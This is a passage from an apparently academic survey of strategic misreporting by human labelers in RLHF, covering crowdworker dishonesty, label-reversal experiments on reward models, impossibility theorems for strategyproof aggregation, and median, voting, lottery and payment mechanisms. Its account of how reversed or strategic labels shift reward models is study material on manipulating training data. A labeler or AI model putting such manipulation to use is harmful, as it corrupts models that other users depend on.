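People who label data for money sometimes lie to the platforms that employ them. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) cite research on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They report that a substantial number of workers answer screening questions falsely, claiming a background, experience or device they don't have to get better-paid work.

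These workers lie about themselves for the pay. Someone who pretends to be a nurse may still judge medical answers as honestly as they can, in which case the labels are sincere but less expert than the developer thinks. The practice is good evidence that workers respond to a platform's incentives, but little evidence of whether they care what the finished model does.

Hao and Duan also mention a case closer to steering, the "wet bias" of weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain. They say forecasters do this to gain more influence on a platform's combined prediction. But a forecaster might also exaggerate because people forgive an unexpected dry day more easily than an unexpected wet one.

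Ordinary users supply preference data too. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) points out that the usual quality checks don't suit this setting, because the company doesn't choose the questions and can't make users judge the same pair twice. The paper proposes taking the two answers from different models, one known to be better. Careful users should prefer the better model's answers more often, while careless users should pick each model's about half the time.

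This test is meant to catch careless users, and a strategic user could pass it easily. Suppose careful users prefer the better model 70 percent of the time. One user votes honestly except on a favourite subject, where they always reverse their choice, and that subject accounts for 5 percent of their votes. The better model still wins 68 percent of that user's votes, so the method would rate the user as 90 percent attentive. A user with sincere but unusual tastes could score much worse.

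### Answers that change without a motive

Many labels that look false are not attempts to steer the model. In PRISM, a dataset in which people score models' answers, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where the same person had scored an identical prompt and answer at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person had no real opinion, and that in another 14 they had made one up on the spot. These people were probably not trying to steer the model, since someone who wanted to promote an answer would score it highly every time.

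In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different words, 17 percent of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart. This figure comes from only three such pairs, which 100 annotators rated.

The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts as less harmful than the more consistent half did, so removing the most inconsistent annotators could change 18.6 percent of the majority's verdicts. Some of this pattern may come from the scale, because an annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. It is also unclear whether the new verdicts would be better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model, and if the inconsistent annotators are in fact more permissive, filtering removes their views about harm as well as noise.

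A consistency filter could increase the share of strategic annotators, because someone who always favours the same kind of answer looks very reliable. If five of 100 annotators are strategic and the developer removes the less consistent half, all five remain and their share doubles from 5 to 10 percent.

Wu used a different test of how firmly people hold their preferences. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of answers from models. After some choices, participants saw their chosen answer on a new page and were asked to justify it. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead. In 91 percent of these 200 trials, the participant didn't say anything was wrong. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's name to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

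The 91 percent includes people who noticed but didn't say so. Across the experiment, 40 percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, either in their justifications or in a questionnaire afterwards. Participants also had no side-by-side view to check their memory against. And in real labeling nobody swaps the answers, so the platform would have recorded the original choice correctly. The experiment doesn't show that 91 percent of preference labels are wrong. It more clearly casts doubt on written justifications, which some dataset builders collect as a check on quality. If people can defend a choice they never made, a plausible reason is poor evidence that a label is sincere.

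### How far false labels move a reward model

In the label-corruption test mentioned earlier, from the same paper, Wu reversed the labels on a random share of about 160,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. The reward signal was the average gap between the scores of the preferred and the rejected answers. Reversing a sixth of the labels halved the signal in the 86-million-parameter model, and it took about twice as many reversed labels to halve it in the 2-billion-parameter model.

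Reversing smaller shares of the labels also had an effect. With 10 percent reversed, the smaller model's accuracy on new comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but it changed its verdict on 11 percent of them. Some of those changes might have happened in any retraining. With 30 percent reversed at random, it changed 20 percent of its verdicts, and when the 30 percent were the closest calls, it changed 40 percent.

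Wu tested how this would affect a model's output by having a language model write up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and using the corrupted reward models to pick the best. A reward model trained on clean labels then scored the picks. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than randomly chosen answers, although the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. This procedure imitates preference tuning but doesn't change the language model, so the effect on a fully tuned model could be larger or smaller.

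Randomly reversing labels is a poor way to simulate strategic misreporting. Suppose 60 percent of honest labels favour answer A over answer B. Reversing a random 10 percent of all the labels leaves A with 58 percent, because some errors help A and others hurt it. If the same number of false labels all come from people who prefer A but vote for B, A falls to 50 percent. Random errors don't overturn a majority on average unless they affect more than half the labels. A reward model that tolerates 20 percent random errors therefore may not tolerate the same share of strategic ones.

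The effect of a misreport also depends on how the developer combines votes. Huang, Zong and colleagues note in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) that standard training treats a 3–2 vote like a 5–0 vote. So if one dishonest voter tips a close vote, the model learns the reversed label as if the vote had been unanimous.

### Catching a labeler in the act

The Valencia experiment is the only one of these studies to document people misreporting to move a fitted model, and that model was a line through eight reports. None of the studies documents a labeler misreporting to steer a deployed language model. The argument that labelers would do so is based on the incentives identified in theory and on the students' readiness to exploit similar incentives for a few cents a round.

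Ordinary preference data can hardly show whether labelers misreport, because a labeler who lies consistently gives the same answers as one who sincerely holds the minority view. Researchers could avoid this problem by copying the Valencia design. They would assign each labeler a set of preferences, tune a small model on everyone's comparisons, and pay labelers according to how well the model's answers matched their assigned preferences. In a field version, researchers could tell a random half of labelers that their choices will train a model they use themselves. If the two halves answered differently, the researchers would still have to work out whether the labelers who were told this were lying or just paying more attention.

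## How much alignment does a strategyproof preference learner give up?

Labelers can gain by misreporting their preferences, whether a developer trains one pooled reward model or estimates each person's rewards separately. The developer might therefore look for a strategyproof method, but voting theory severely limits what such a method can achieve.

The main result is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. If voters may rank the candidates in any order and at least three can win, a strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed voter's favourite among the possible winners always wins. A majority vote between two fixed candidates is also strategyproof, but then no third candidate can win, however popular. The theorem also limits truthful rules for choosing among three or more classifiers.

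Gibbard later extended the theorem to rules that turn rankings into lotteries. A strategyproof rule of this kind must be a random mixture of rules that each either use only one voter's ballot or choose only between two fixed candidates. Random dictatorship is the best-known example.

### From elections to preference tuning

Kleine Buening and colleagues use these theorems to show that, with k labelers, a strategyproof RLHF method can in the worst case achieve at most 1/k of the best possible social welfare. More data doesn't help, because the limit holds even if the method learns everyone's reported rewards exactly. The proof turns any election into a preference-tuning problem:

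1. Take an election with k voters and at least four candidates. Create one prompt, with one possible output per candidate, and give each output a feature that no other output has. A labeler's weights on the features can then express any set of rewards.
2. Turn each ballot into rewards. The voter's first choice is worth 1, the second is worth slightly less than 1, and the rest are worth almost nothing, in the order of the ballot.
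3. Run the RLHF method and elect the candidate whose output it chooses. If a voter could gain from a false ballot, a labeler could gain from the matching false rewards. A strategyproof RLHF method therefore gives a strategyproof voting rule.
4. When all the ballots are identical, the method has to choose the first or second choice, since anything else would produce almost no welfare. With four or more candidates, this means that at least three of them can win under some set of ballots.
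5. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the voting rule is a dictatorship, so on these problems the RLHF method always follows the same labeler.

Suppose there are ten labelers and the dictator disagrees with the other nine:

| Output | Dictator's reward | Reward of each other labeler | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.99 | 1 | 9.99 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.99 | 8.92 |
| D | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

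The method chooses A, which produces a tenth of the welfare that B would. Choosing B would leave the dictator only 0.01 worse off. But a method that chose B here would no longer be a dictatorship, so in some other case a labeler could gain by lying.

The limit describes the worst case, and the others would lose nothing under a dictator who shared their tastes. But a dictatorship doesn't guarantee even a tenth of the best total. If the dictator valued A at 0.01 and everything else less, the method would still choose A and get about 0.1 percent of that total.

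Lotteries do better when there are few outputs. Picking one of four outputs with equal odds ignores the reports, so nobody can gain by lying, and it achieves at least a quarter of the best welfare if no reward is negative. The proof for lotteries therefore needs more outputs than labelers. Each of ten labelers has a private favourite worth 1 to them, and everyone values the same compromise at 0.99. The compromise's total reward is 9.9, but random dictatorship never chooses it and gets about 1. The construction uses 410 outputs to bring the limit for every strategyproof lottery within a percentage point of one tenth.

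This part of the proof has a gap, because it treats every rule that uses one labeler's ballot as a dictatorship. Suppose the developer draws a labeler at random and tosses a coin between that labeler's two favourite outputs. Labelers still do best by reporting honestly, and in the example the rule chooses the compromise half the time and gets about 55 percent of the maximum welfare. Giving each labeler many private favourites ahead of the compromise repairs the argument for lotteries based on rankings, since a strategyproof lottery that treats all outputs alike can't give a lower-ranked choice better odds than a higher-ranked one.

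Preference data can also show how strongly labelers feel, and Gibbard's theorem on rankings doesn't cover lotteries that use this information. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that explicitly describing all strategyproof lotteries for people who maximise their expected reward is a long-standing open problem. The 1/k limit is therefore better established for deterministic methods than for lotteries.

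### Choosing a whole ranking

A reward model scores every output, so it also ranks them. Lederer (2026) shows in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* that choosing a ranking instead of a single winner usually doesn't make honest reporting easier to achieve, even though a ranking seems to leave more room for compromise.

Each voter submits a ranking, and a rule combines these into one ranking for the group. Voters want the result to contradict their own ranking on as few pairs of options as possible. Lederer's main theorem concerns rules that treat all voters alike and that place one option above another whenever every voter does. No such rule is strategyproof if there are five or more options and an even number of voters, or if there are four options and the number of voters is divisible by four.

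The theorem leaves several cases open:

- With three or fewer options, the Kemeny rule is strategyproof, given suitable tie-breaking. This rule chooses the ranking that has the fewest disagreements with the ballots in total.
- With four options and three or five voters, a computer search found strategyproof rules that meet both conditions.
- With five or more options and an odd number of voters, the theorem doesn't settle the question. Lederer proves impossibility for three or more voters only under a stronger condition, that the rule must also respect any preference shared by all voters but one.
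- If the rule may treat voters differently, some strategyproof rules exist that aren't dictatorships.

The proof relied on a computer. For two voters and five options, there are 14,400 pairs of ballots, each with up to 120 possible results. A program encoded the conditions as a logical formula with about 59 million clauses, and a solver showed in under a minute that no rule satisfies them all. Lederer extended this case, and a similar one with four voters and four options, by copying voters and adding options at the bottom of every ballot. The proof checker Isabelle verified the whole theorem.

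The Kemeny rule already fails to be strategyproof with four options. In one of Lederer's five-voter examples, a voter whose true ranking is b, c, d, a swaps b and c on the ballot, which reduces the number of pairs on which the result contradicts the true ranking from four to three. The Borda count, which pooled reward models roughly follow, has a worse problem. Even a voter whose true ranking is contradicted on every pair can sometimes gain by lying, and no lie can make the result worse for that voter.

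These results matter less for preference tuning than the 1/k theorem. Labelers mostly care about the final policy's answers and may not mind how the reward model ranks answers the policy never produces. Lederer's measure counts a disagreement over the two worst options as heavily as one over the two best. The theorem also doesn't measure how much welfare a strategyproof ranking rule would lose.

### Taking the median of each weight

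To avoid the 1/k limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the developer can vary each feature of the policy's outputs independently. The achievable feature averages then form a rectangle when there are two features and a box when there are more. The election construction violates this assumption because its features are the outputs themselves. Their probabilities must add up to 1, so making one output more likely makes others less likely.

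Their method is called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes the observed choices most probable. The method has four steps:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each labeler's comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, draw a confidence set, a region that very probably contains the weights behind the labeler's answers. The region is wide for features that rarely differed between the outputs the labeler compared.
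3. Choose one possible set of weights from each labeler's region and take the median separately for each feature. Repeat this for every combination of choices, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. For each policy, find its lowest reward under any of these medians. Choose the policy for which that lowest reward is highest.

If there is enough data, each region shrinks to a point and the method simply maximises reward under the median weights. Suppose three labelers judge outputs by their detail and caution:

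| | Weight on detail | Weight on caution |
|---|---|---|
| Hana | 1 | 0.4 |
| Ivo | 0.2 | 1 |
| June | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Median | 0.6 | 0.4 |

First suppose the model can give only two outputs, which violates the assumption. Output A scores 1/2 for both features, and output B scores 3/4 for detail and 0 for caution. Under the median weights, A is worth 0.5 and B 0.45, so the method chooses A. Hana values A at 0.7 and B at 0.75. If Hana claims not to care about caution, the median weight on caution falls to 0.25, the method switches to B, and Hana gains 0.05. The average true reward falls from 0.575 to 0.45.

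Now suppose the model can also combine B's detail with A's caution. Both median weights are positive, so the method chooses this output whether or not Hana lies. Hana values it at 0.95.

When features vary independently, the best policy raises each feature as far as possible if its median weight is positive and lowers it as far as possible if the median is negative. The size of the median doesn't matter, so a labeler who likes caution could gain only by turning a negative median positive. As with the median of single numbers, no false report can do this, because the labeler's honest weight is already above the median.

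### What noisy estimates add

With a limited number of comparisons, the method is only approximately strategyproof. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with high probability, labeler i can gain at most about

κᵢ √(d/n),

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons from each labeler. More features mean more weights to estimate, and four times as many comparisons halve the limit. The coverage coefficient κᵢ is large if some possible policy relies on features that labeler i's comparisons hardly tested. If the pairs almost never differ in humour, for instance, the data reveal little about how much the labeler likes it. Labelers can't change κᵢ, because it depends on the pairs they receive and not on their answers.

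The remaining incentive to lie comes from estimation error. A labeler who slightly likes caution may, by chance, give answers that suggest a slight dislike of it, and exaggerating makes this mistake less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that this doesn't harm the group, because it helps the method get the sign of the labeler's weight right.

The formula leaves out a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward. This factor is about 5 when the largest reward is 1 and about 22 when it is 3, so keeping the same limit would take about 19 times as many comparisons. People with strong preferences pick the same side almost every time, which makes it hard to estimate how strong those preferences are.

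The welfare lost, compared with the best policy, is at most about

√(d/k) + k √(d/n),

with the second term also multiplied by a coverage coefficient. This coefficient only requires comparisons that test the features of the best policy. The bound on lying has to consider every policy, because a false report could lead the method to any of them.

The second term is the error from estimating the weights. It includes the factor k because the proof adds up the estimation errors of all the labelers. Ignoring constants and coverage, the second term is no larger than the first only if each labeler supplies at least k³ comparisons, which means 1,000 each for ten labelers and a million each for 100. The true requirement may be much lower, because if every labeler's estimated weight on a feature is off by at most 0.1, the median is also off by at most 0.1, however many labelers there are.

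The first term is the loss from using the median weights when social welfare depends on the average weights. Kleine Buening and colleagues treat the labelers as a random sample and conclude that this loss disappears as k grows. But that holds only if the population's median and average are equal, a condition their proof does not account for. Suppose six of ten labelers slightly dislike humour, with a weight of −0.1, and the other four love it, with a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.34 but the median is −0.1, so the method minimizes humour. If humour can range from −1 to 1, the average reward is −0.34 when it could have been 0.34. The loss would be the same with 1,000 labelers in the same proportions.

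The method gives up some alignment to make exaggeration useless. It takes what amounts to a majority vote on each feature, so a minority that cares intensely counts no more than one that hardly cares.

### How well the assumptions fit a language model

The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues leaves out the usual RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting model. With that penalty, the size of the median weight matters again. Suppose half of the starting model's answers contain a joke, and three labelers have weights of −1, 0.2 and 1 on jokes. With a penalty strength of 1, the median weight of 0.2 raises the share with jokes to 55 percent. The labeler at 0.2 wants as many jokes as possible, because their linear reward keeps rising with the share of jokes. By reporting 1, this labeler raises the median to 1 and the share to 73 percent.

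Language models also have trouble changing one feature of a text without changing others. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked models to rewrite texts with specified changes to three of four attributes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. For Llama-3.3-70B, the best of the Llama models on this measure, the unintended part of a typical change was 72 percent as large as the whole change. More precise instructions didn't solve the problem.

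However, the assumption is about what some policy could do, not what a model does when a user asks. Chang and colleagues got much closer to the requested changes by generating many rewrites and keeping the best one. Fine-tuning a small model on two attributes worked about as well as choosing the best of 128 rewrites, although some side effects remained. Newer models may separate such attributes better. But no model can vary all features independently, because some are linked by their meaning. For example, a complete answer to a complicated question can't also be very short.

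The assumption of linear rewards still allows for complicated tastes. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that rewards only need to be linear in the features the developer chooses, and the developer can add features to capture these tastes. Suppose length runs from 0 to 1 and a labeler wants answers of length 1/2. If the developer adds squared length as a second feature, a reward with a weight of 1 on length and −1 on squared length captures this preference. But the two features can't vary independently, since a policy that always gives the longest answers also has the highest squared length. Adding features like this therefore breaks the independence assumption that makes the median strategyproof.

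Developers don't know the relevant features in advance either. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) also describe each person's reward as a weighted sum of shared features, but they learn the features from many people's comparisons. They note that people may not know their own criteria. If the labelers who train the features also have a stake in the final policy, they might gain by influencing which features the model learns, and the guarantee for the median doesn't cover this. A developer could reduce the risk by learning the features from a different group.

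Keeping a separate dataset for each labeler only requires an anonymous ID on every comparison, but collecting enough comparisons from each person is harder. Barreto and colleagues find that, for a fixed total number of comparisons, their bound on prediction error is lowest when every comparison comes from a new person. They want to predict the preferences of people outside the training data, which requires a variety of labelers, whereas the median method needs a lot of data from each one. Once the features are fixed, their method can adapt the reward model to a new person with a few examples. A few examples may be enough to personalise a model, but they give little protection against lying. With 10 features and 30 comparisons per labeler, √(d/n) is still about 0.6, before multiplying by the coverage coefficient and the factor for large rewards.

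## Can voting question by question, or a lottery, do better?

The median method is truthful only if a model can vary each feature of its answers independently, and language models can't. Wojtowicz and colleagues drop this assumption and judge a model by its overall effect on people, though they still treat a person's reward as a weighted sum of features.

In their framework, a deployed model faces a stream of two-way questions. Each question is a prompt with two candidate answers, and the model gives one of them with some probability. Suppose an assistant faces only two such questions, equally often. On one it can be frank or guarded, and the frank answer has one unit more detail and one unit less caution. On the other it can give a long or a short answer, and the long one has one unit more of both features. Three people care about the result:

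| | Weight on detail | Weight on caution | Gain from frank over guarded | Gain from long over short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Lena | 1 | −3 | 4 | −2 |
| Milo | −1 | 2 | −3 | 1 |

### Impact vectors

For each question z, let α_z be the features of one answer minus those of the other, and let p_z be the probability that the model gives the first of these answers. The model's impact vector is

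ψ = the average over all questions of (p_z − ½) α_z.

The impact vector measures how much more of each feature users get than they would if the model chose every answer by coin toss. A person's welfare, measured against the same baseline, is the dot product of their weights and the impact vector. An assistant that is always frank and always long has the impact (½, 0), which gives Kai 1.5, Lena 0.5 and Milo −0.5. Two models with the same impact give each person the same welfare, even if they answer particular questions differently.

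The set of possible impacts is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. This is easy to see if a developer can set each probability separately, because averaging two lists of probabilities also averages their impacts. In the example, the set is a diamond with corners at (½, 0), (0, ½), (−½, 0) and (0, −½), one for each combination of fixed answers.

A real model has far fewer parameters than questions, so it can't produce every list of probabilities. In the framework, the model has one weight per feature, in a list θ, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns these weights into probabilities. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a model can still produce every impact inside the set and can get as close as the developer likes to those on the edge:

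1. Let Φ(θ) be the average over all questions of log(1 + exp(α_z·θ)) − ½ α_z·θ. This function is convex, and its gradient is exactly the model's impact.
2. To reach a target impact t, look for the weights that maximise t·θ − Φ(θ).
3. As the weights grow in any direction, Φ eventually rises as fast as the most extreme impact in that direction allows. A target inside the set is less extreme, so t·θ rises more slowly and a maximum exists.
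4. At the maximum the gradient is zero, so the model's impact equals t.

### The menu principle

A person's menu is the set of impacts they could bring about by changing their own report while everyone else's reports stay fixed. Their own report cannot change this menu, so a lie can only get them a different item from it. A rule is therefore strategyproof exactly when honesty always gets each person their favourite item from their menu.

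The principle comes from a 1990 paper by Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) proposes using menus to explain rules that match applicants to institutions, because applicants can then see in one sentence why honesty is best. Menus also show how much influence each person has. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) explains that a dictator's menu contains every outcome, while everyone else's contains only one. In truthful regression, a contributor's menu is the range of predictions between their two limits.

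We can use the principle to test a rule, but it doesn't tell us how to find one that passes. The developer deploys a single model, which has to be each person's favourite from their own menu.

### A separate vote on each question

Voting question by question meets this requirement. The developer uses each person's reported weights to work out which answer they prefer on each question, then sets the model's probabilities from these votes. The developer could use majority rule throughout, or let doctors settle the medical questions. Any rule works if it is fixed in advance, an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely, and an answer that everyone prefers always wins.

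Honesty is the best strategy because a person's welfare is a sum over questions, and their vote on one question affects only that question's term. By reporting honestly, they vote for the answer they prefer on every question, which makes each term as large as possible.

With majority voting, the assistant is frank, because Kai and Lena prefer that, and gives long answers, because Kai and Milo prefer those. Kai has the deciding vote on both questions, so Kai's menu contains all four combinations. Milo can't stop the assistant from being frank and can only choose between long answers, which give Milo a welfare of −0.5, and short ones, which give −1. The result is bad for Milo, but Milo can't improve it by lying.

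The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that people may rank the outcomes in any order. Here, anyone whose favourite combination is frank and long must rank guarded and short last.

Economists had already found similar rules for other decisions. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) traces "voting by issues" to Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti, and says its great advantage is that it extends to many dimensions. *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules* (2022) describes a 1991 result by Barberà and colleagues about groups that choose which items on a list to accept. The result assumes that every selection must be possible and that members' preferences are separable, meaning that whether they want an item doesn't depend on which others the group accepts. Under these conditions, the strategyproof rules are exactly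 those that hold a separate vote on each item. For AI models, Wojtowicz and colleagues prove only that every rule of this kind is truthful, so other truthful rules may exist.

### A lottery that one model can reproduce

If the probability of each answer equals its share of the votes, the rule is a random dictatorship. It has the same average effect as drawing a person at random for each question and giving the answer they prefer. The lottery can weight people unequally, as long as the weights don't depend on the reports.

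In the example, the assistant is frank two-thirds of the time and gives long answers two-thirds of the time. This gives Kai 0.5, Lena 0.17 and Milo −0.17. The total is 0.5, compared with 1.5 under majority voting, because the lottery often picks the person in the minority.

A developer can run this lottery with one model instead of training a separate model for each person. The three people's ideal impacts are (½, 0), (0, −½) and (0, ½), and their average is (⅙, 0). That point lies inside the diamond, so some model produces it. This model has a weight of 0.69 on detail and 0 on caution, so it chooses the frank answer and the long answer with probability ⅔ each.

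When there are more questions than features, the single model matches the lottery's impact but may not match its probability on every question. Suppose two of three people like detail and the third dislikes it. The model faces two questions equally often, and the answers differ by one unit of detail on the first and two units on the second. The lottery picks the more detailed answer 67 percent of the time on both questions, while the single model picks it about 60 percent of the time on the first and 70 percent on the second. Everyone's average welfare is the same under both methods.

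A single model can approach some lotteries but not match them exactly. If all three people in the original example wanted long answers, the model would have to give long answers with certainty, which would require infinitely large weights.

### When pooled RLHF becomes truthful

Ordinary pooled RLHF can unintentionally have the same effect as the lottery. Let μ_z be the share of labels that favour the first answer to question z. For the reward model that best fits the pooled labels, the average of (μ_z − p_z) α_z over the training questions is zero, so the model's choices contain the same average amount of every feature as the labelers' choices. If the deployed model faces the same mix of questions, it has the same impact as following a randomly drawn labeler's choice on each question.

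If labelers always pick the answer they prefer, μ_z is the vote share. Wojtowicz and colleagues conclude that pooled RLHF is then a form of voting question by question, and therefore strategyproof. If each labeler also has the same share of the labels on every question, pooled RLHF is a random dictatorship.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that labelers can manipulate RLHF, but in their model even honest answers are noisy, so a labeler can lie by changing how often they pick each answer. They also analyse methods that estimate each labeler's rewards separately.

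Wojtowicz and colleagues show that exaggeration also benefits a labeler under pooled RLHF when answers are noisy. If Kai, Lena and Milo all answer with honest noise, 59 percent of the pooled labels favour the frank answer. If Kai instead picks the frank answer every time, the share rises to 68 percent. A labeler always gains by multiplying their true weights by a number greater than 1, and the larger the number, the more they gain. At the extreme, the labeler always picks the answer they prefer, as an honest labeler would if there were no noise.

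The incentive to exaggerate is small in a large pool of labelers. An honest labeler who gains *a* from getting the better answer instead of the worse one picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + e^*a*). They therefore lose *a*/(1 + e^*a*) on average to noise, which is never more than about 0.28. Exaggerating can recover at most this loss multiplied by the labeler's share of the data. With 1,000 labelers who contribute equally, no one can gain more than about 0.0003 per question.

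Training and deployment questions need to match because a labeler can otherwise lie about questions that users never ask. Suppose users only face choices about detail, but the training data also include pairs that differ only in caution and pairs that differ in both. A labeler who likes both features can vote against caution in the caution-only pairs. The fitted model then attributes more of the popularity of answers with both features to detail.

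The result also requires the model to choose each answer with its fitted probability. In the earlier example about colours, each vote was binary, yet blue's supporters gained by falsely voting for green over red, because the tuned model always gave the colour with the highest reward. If it had used the fitted probabilities, the lie would have left blue's average win rate unchanged and raised green's at red's expense, which blue's supporters don't want. Developers often tune a policy to favour high-reward answers much more strongly than the labelers did, so their version of RLHF may not be truthful.

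### Prompts with more than two answers

A chatbot chooses among countless possible answers to a prompt. Even if there are only three, voting on each pair may not settle which one to give. Halpern and colleagues describe how majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even when each voter's own ranking is consistent.

A random dictatorship avoids such cycles by drawing one labeler at random and giving that person's favourite answer. But *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that pooled comparisons don't reveal how many people have each favourite. Suppose half the labelers rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, and a random dictatorship would give A or C with equal odds. If the rankings are B, A, C and C, A, B instead, every pair still splits 50–50, but the lottery should give B or C. The developer therefore has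 to know which comparisons came from the same person, or ask people directly for their favourite.

Kim and colleagues propose an approximation that uses only pooled data. The share of people whose favourite is answer A can't exceed A's vote share against its toughest rival, so their rule gives each answer a probability proportional to its lowest vote share against any rival. This limits manipulation, but people can still gain by lying. A group that makes up a share w of the population can raise its favourite's probability to at most (1 + w)/2, and usually to less.

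They tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. When one group manipulated the result, the probability of choosing its favourite film rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, but by less than 0.1 points under a version of their rule that leans slightly towards majority winners. However, their rule's choices were less popular. The basic version's picks beat a randomly chosen film 60 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for RLHF.

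### The cost of ignoring intensity

Votes record which answer people prefer but not how much they care. If Milo's weights were ten times as large, the votes wouldn't change. The total gain from being frank would then be −25, and a guarded assistant that gives long answers would produce the highest possible total welfare, 9.5. Majority voting would produce total welfare of −3 and the lottery −1, so both would be worse for the group than tossing a coin.

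No rule that relies only on votes can guarantee any positive fraction of the best total welfare. Suppose two people each gain 1 from an answer and a third loses M, and the opposite answer reverses these gains and losses. The votes don't reveal M, so the rule gives the first answer with the same probability p whatever M is. If p is above ½, the expected total is negative when M is 10. If p is ½ or less, the expected total is zero or negative when M is 1, even though always giving the first answer would make it positive.

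Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss is unbounded for every random dictatorship, even when people vote on many questions. Their proof uses a dispute in which one person's strong preference balances everyone else's weak opposition, while all of them share a slight interest in something else. The lottery follows people's sides in the dispute, where the gains and losses cancel out, and neglects almost all the shared interest. The earlier theorem that limits strategyproof methods to 1/k of the best welfare used rewards that were never negative. Here, zero is the reward from a coin toss, and rewards can fall below it.

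Noise in the labels preserves some information about how strongly labelers prefer an answer. If two labelers prefer the frank answer by 0.1 and a third prefers the guarded one by 3, about 63 percent of their pooled labels favour the guarded answer, although a majority vote would choose the frank one. Precise labels remove the reward for exaggerating, but they also hide how strong each preference is. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the best possible welfare can become an ever larger multiple of what pooled RLHF achieves as labelers become more precise, and that no other rule that sees one comparison from each labeler can prevent such growth.

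### Losses in four human datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated how much welfare an equal-odds random dictatorship would lose compared with the model that maximises total welfare. They fitted weights to each person's choices in four datasets and treated those weights as that person's true preferences.

| Dataset | Welfare lost | Average majority margin | Accuracy of fitted weights on new choices |
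|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Language-model answers (Community Alignment) | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Food-rescue deliveries | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems (Moral Machine) | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The majority margin is the gap between the two sides' vote shares, so a margin of 0.60 means an 80–20 split. If the same total welfare were at stake on every question and the majority were always on the better side, the lottery would lose 1 minus the margin, or 40 percent for the language-model answers. The actual loss is 26 percent because agreement is stronger on the questions where more welfare is at stake. Majority voting on each question would probably lose less, since the lottery loses welfare even when the majority is right, but the paper doesn't report results for majority voting.

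The figure for language models comes from 2,387 annotators, each with at least 20 comparisons, whose preferences Wojtowicz and colleagues reduced to 15 features. It may overstate the disagreement in ordinary use because, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the dataset's builders told a model to write four answers that "represent diverse values". With ordinary sampling, 60–80 percent of the sets of four answers contained none that expressed traditional values, or none that emphasised economic and physical security.

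The fitted weights are also an imperfect measure of how much people care, since consistent choices look like strong preferences. On the trolley problems, the weights predict new choices only slightly better than chance, so some of the apparent disagreement there may be noise.

Some of the 2,387 annotators are worse off than they would be with a model that tosses a coin, whether the developer maximises total welfare, uses pooled RLHF or runs the lottery. The paper plots these losses but doesn't report how many people have them. When choices are precise, the lottery spreads welfare more evenly than either alternative, but it doesn't protect everyone, as Milo's −0.17 illustrates.

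A developer can instead set a minimum welfare for each person and maximise total welfare subject to those minimums. For the language-model answers, this removes the worst losses but lowers average welfare, mostly because a few annotators' minimums are hard to meet. In the example with Kai, Lena and Milo, the only model that leaves nobody worse off than a coin toss is the coin toss itself. Minimums also bring back the incentive to lie, because the developer calculates them from reported preferences. Someone who is content overall but dislikes one kind of answer could claim to care about almost nothing else, and the model would then have to give that kind of answer less often.

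## Can charges make honest preference reports pay?

The truthful voting rules ignore how much people care about each question. If contributors can pay, a developer can choose the model with the highest total value and still make honesty the best strategy. The developer does this by charging each contributor for the loss their report causes the others. Economists call this the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, after the three people who developed it between 1961 and 1973.

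Suppose a developer has to choose between two models for two groups, which value them as follows, in thousands of euros:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Group 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The developer chooses A. Without group 2, the developer would choose B and group 1 would get 0.9 instead of 0.5, so group 2 pays 0.4. Group 1 pays nothing, because group 2 would get A even without group 1.

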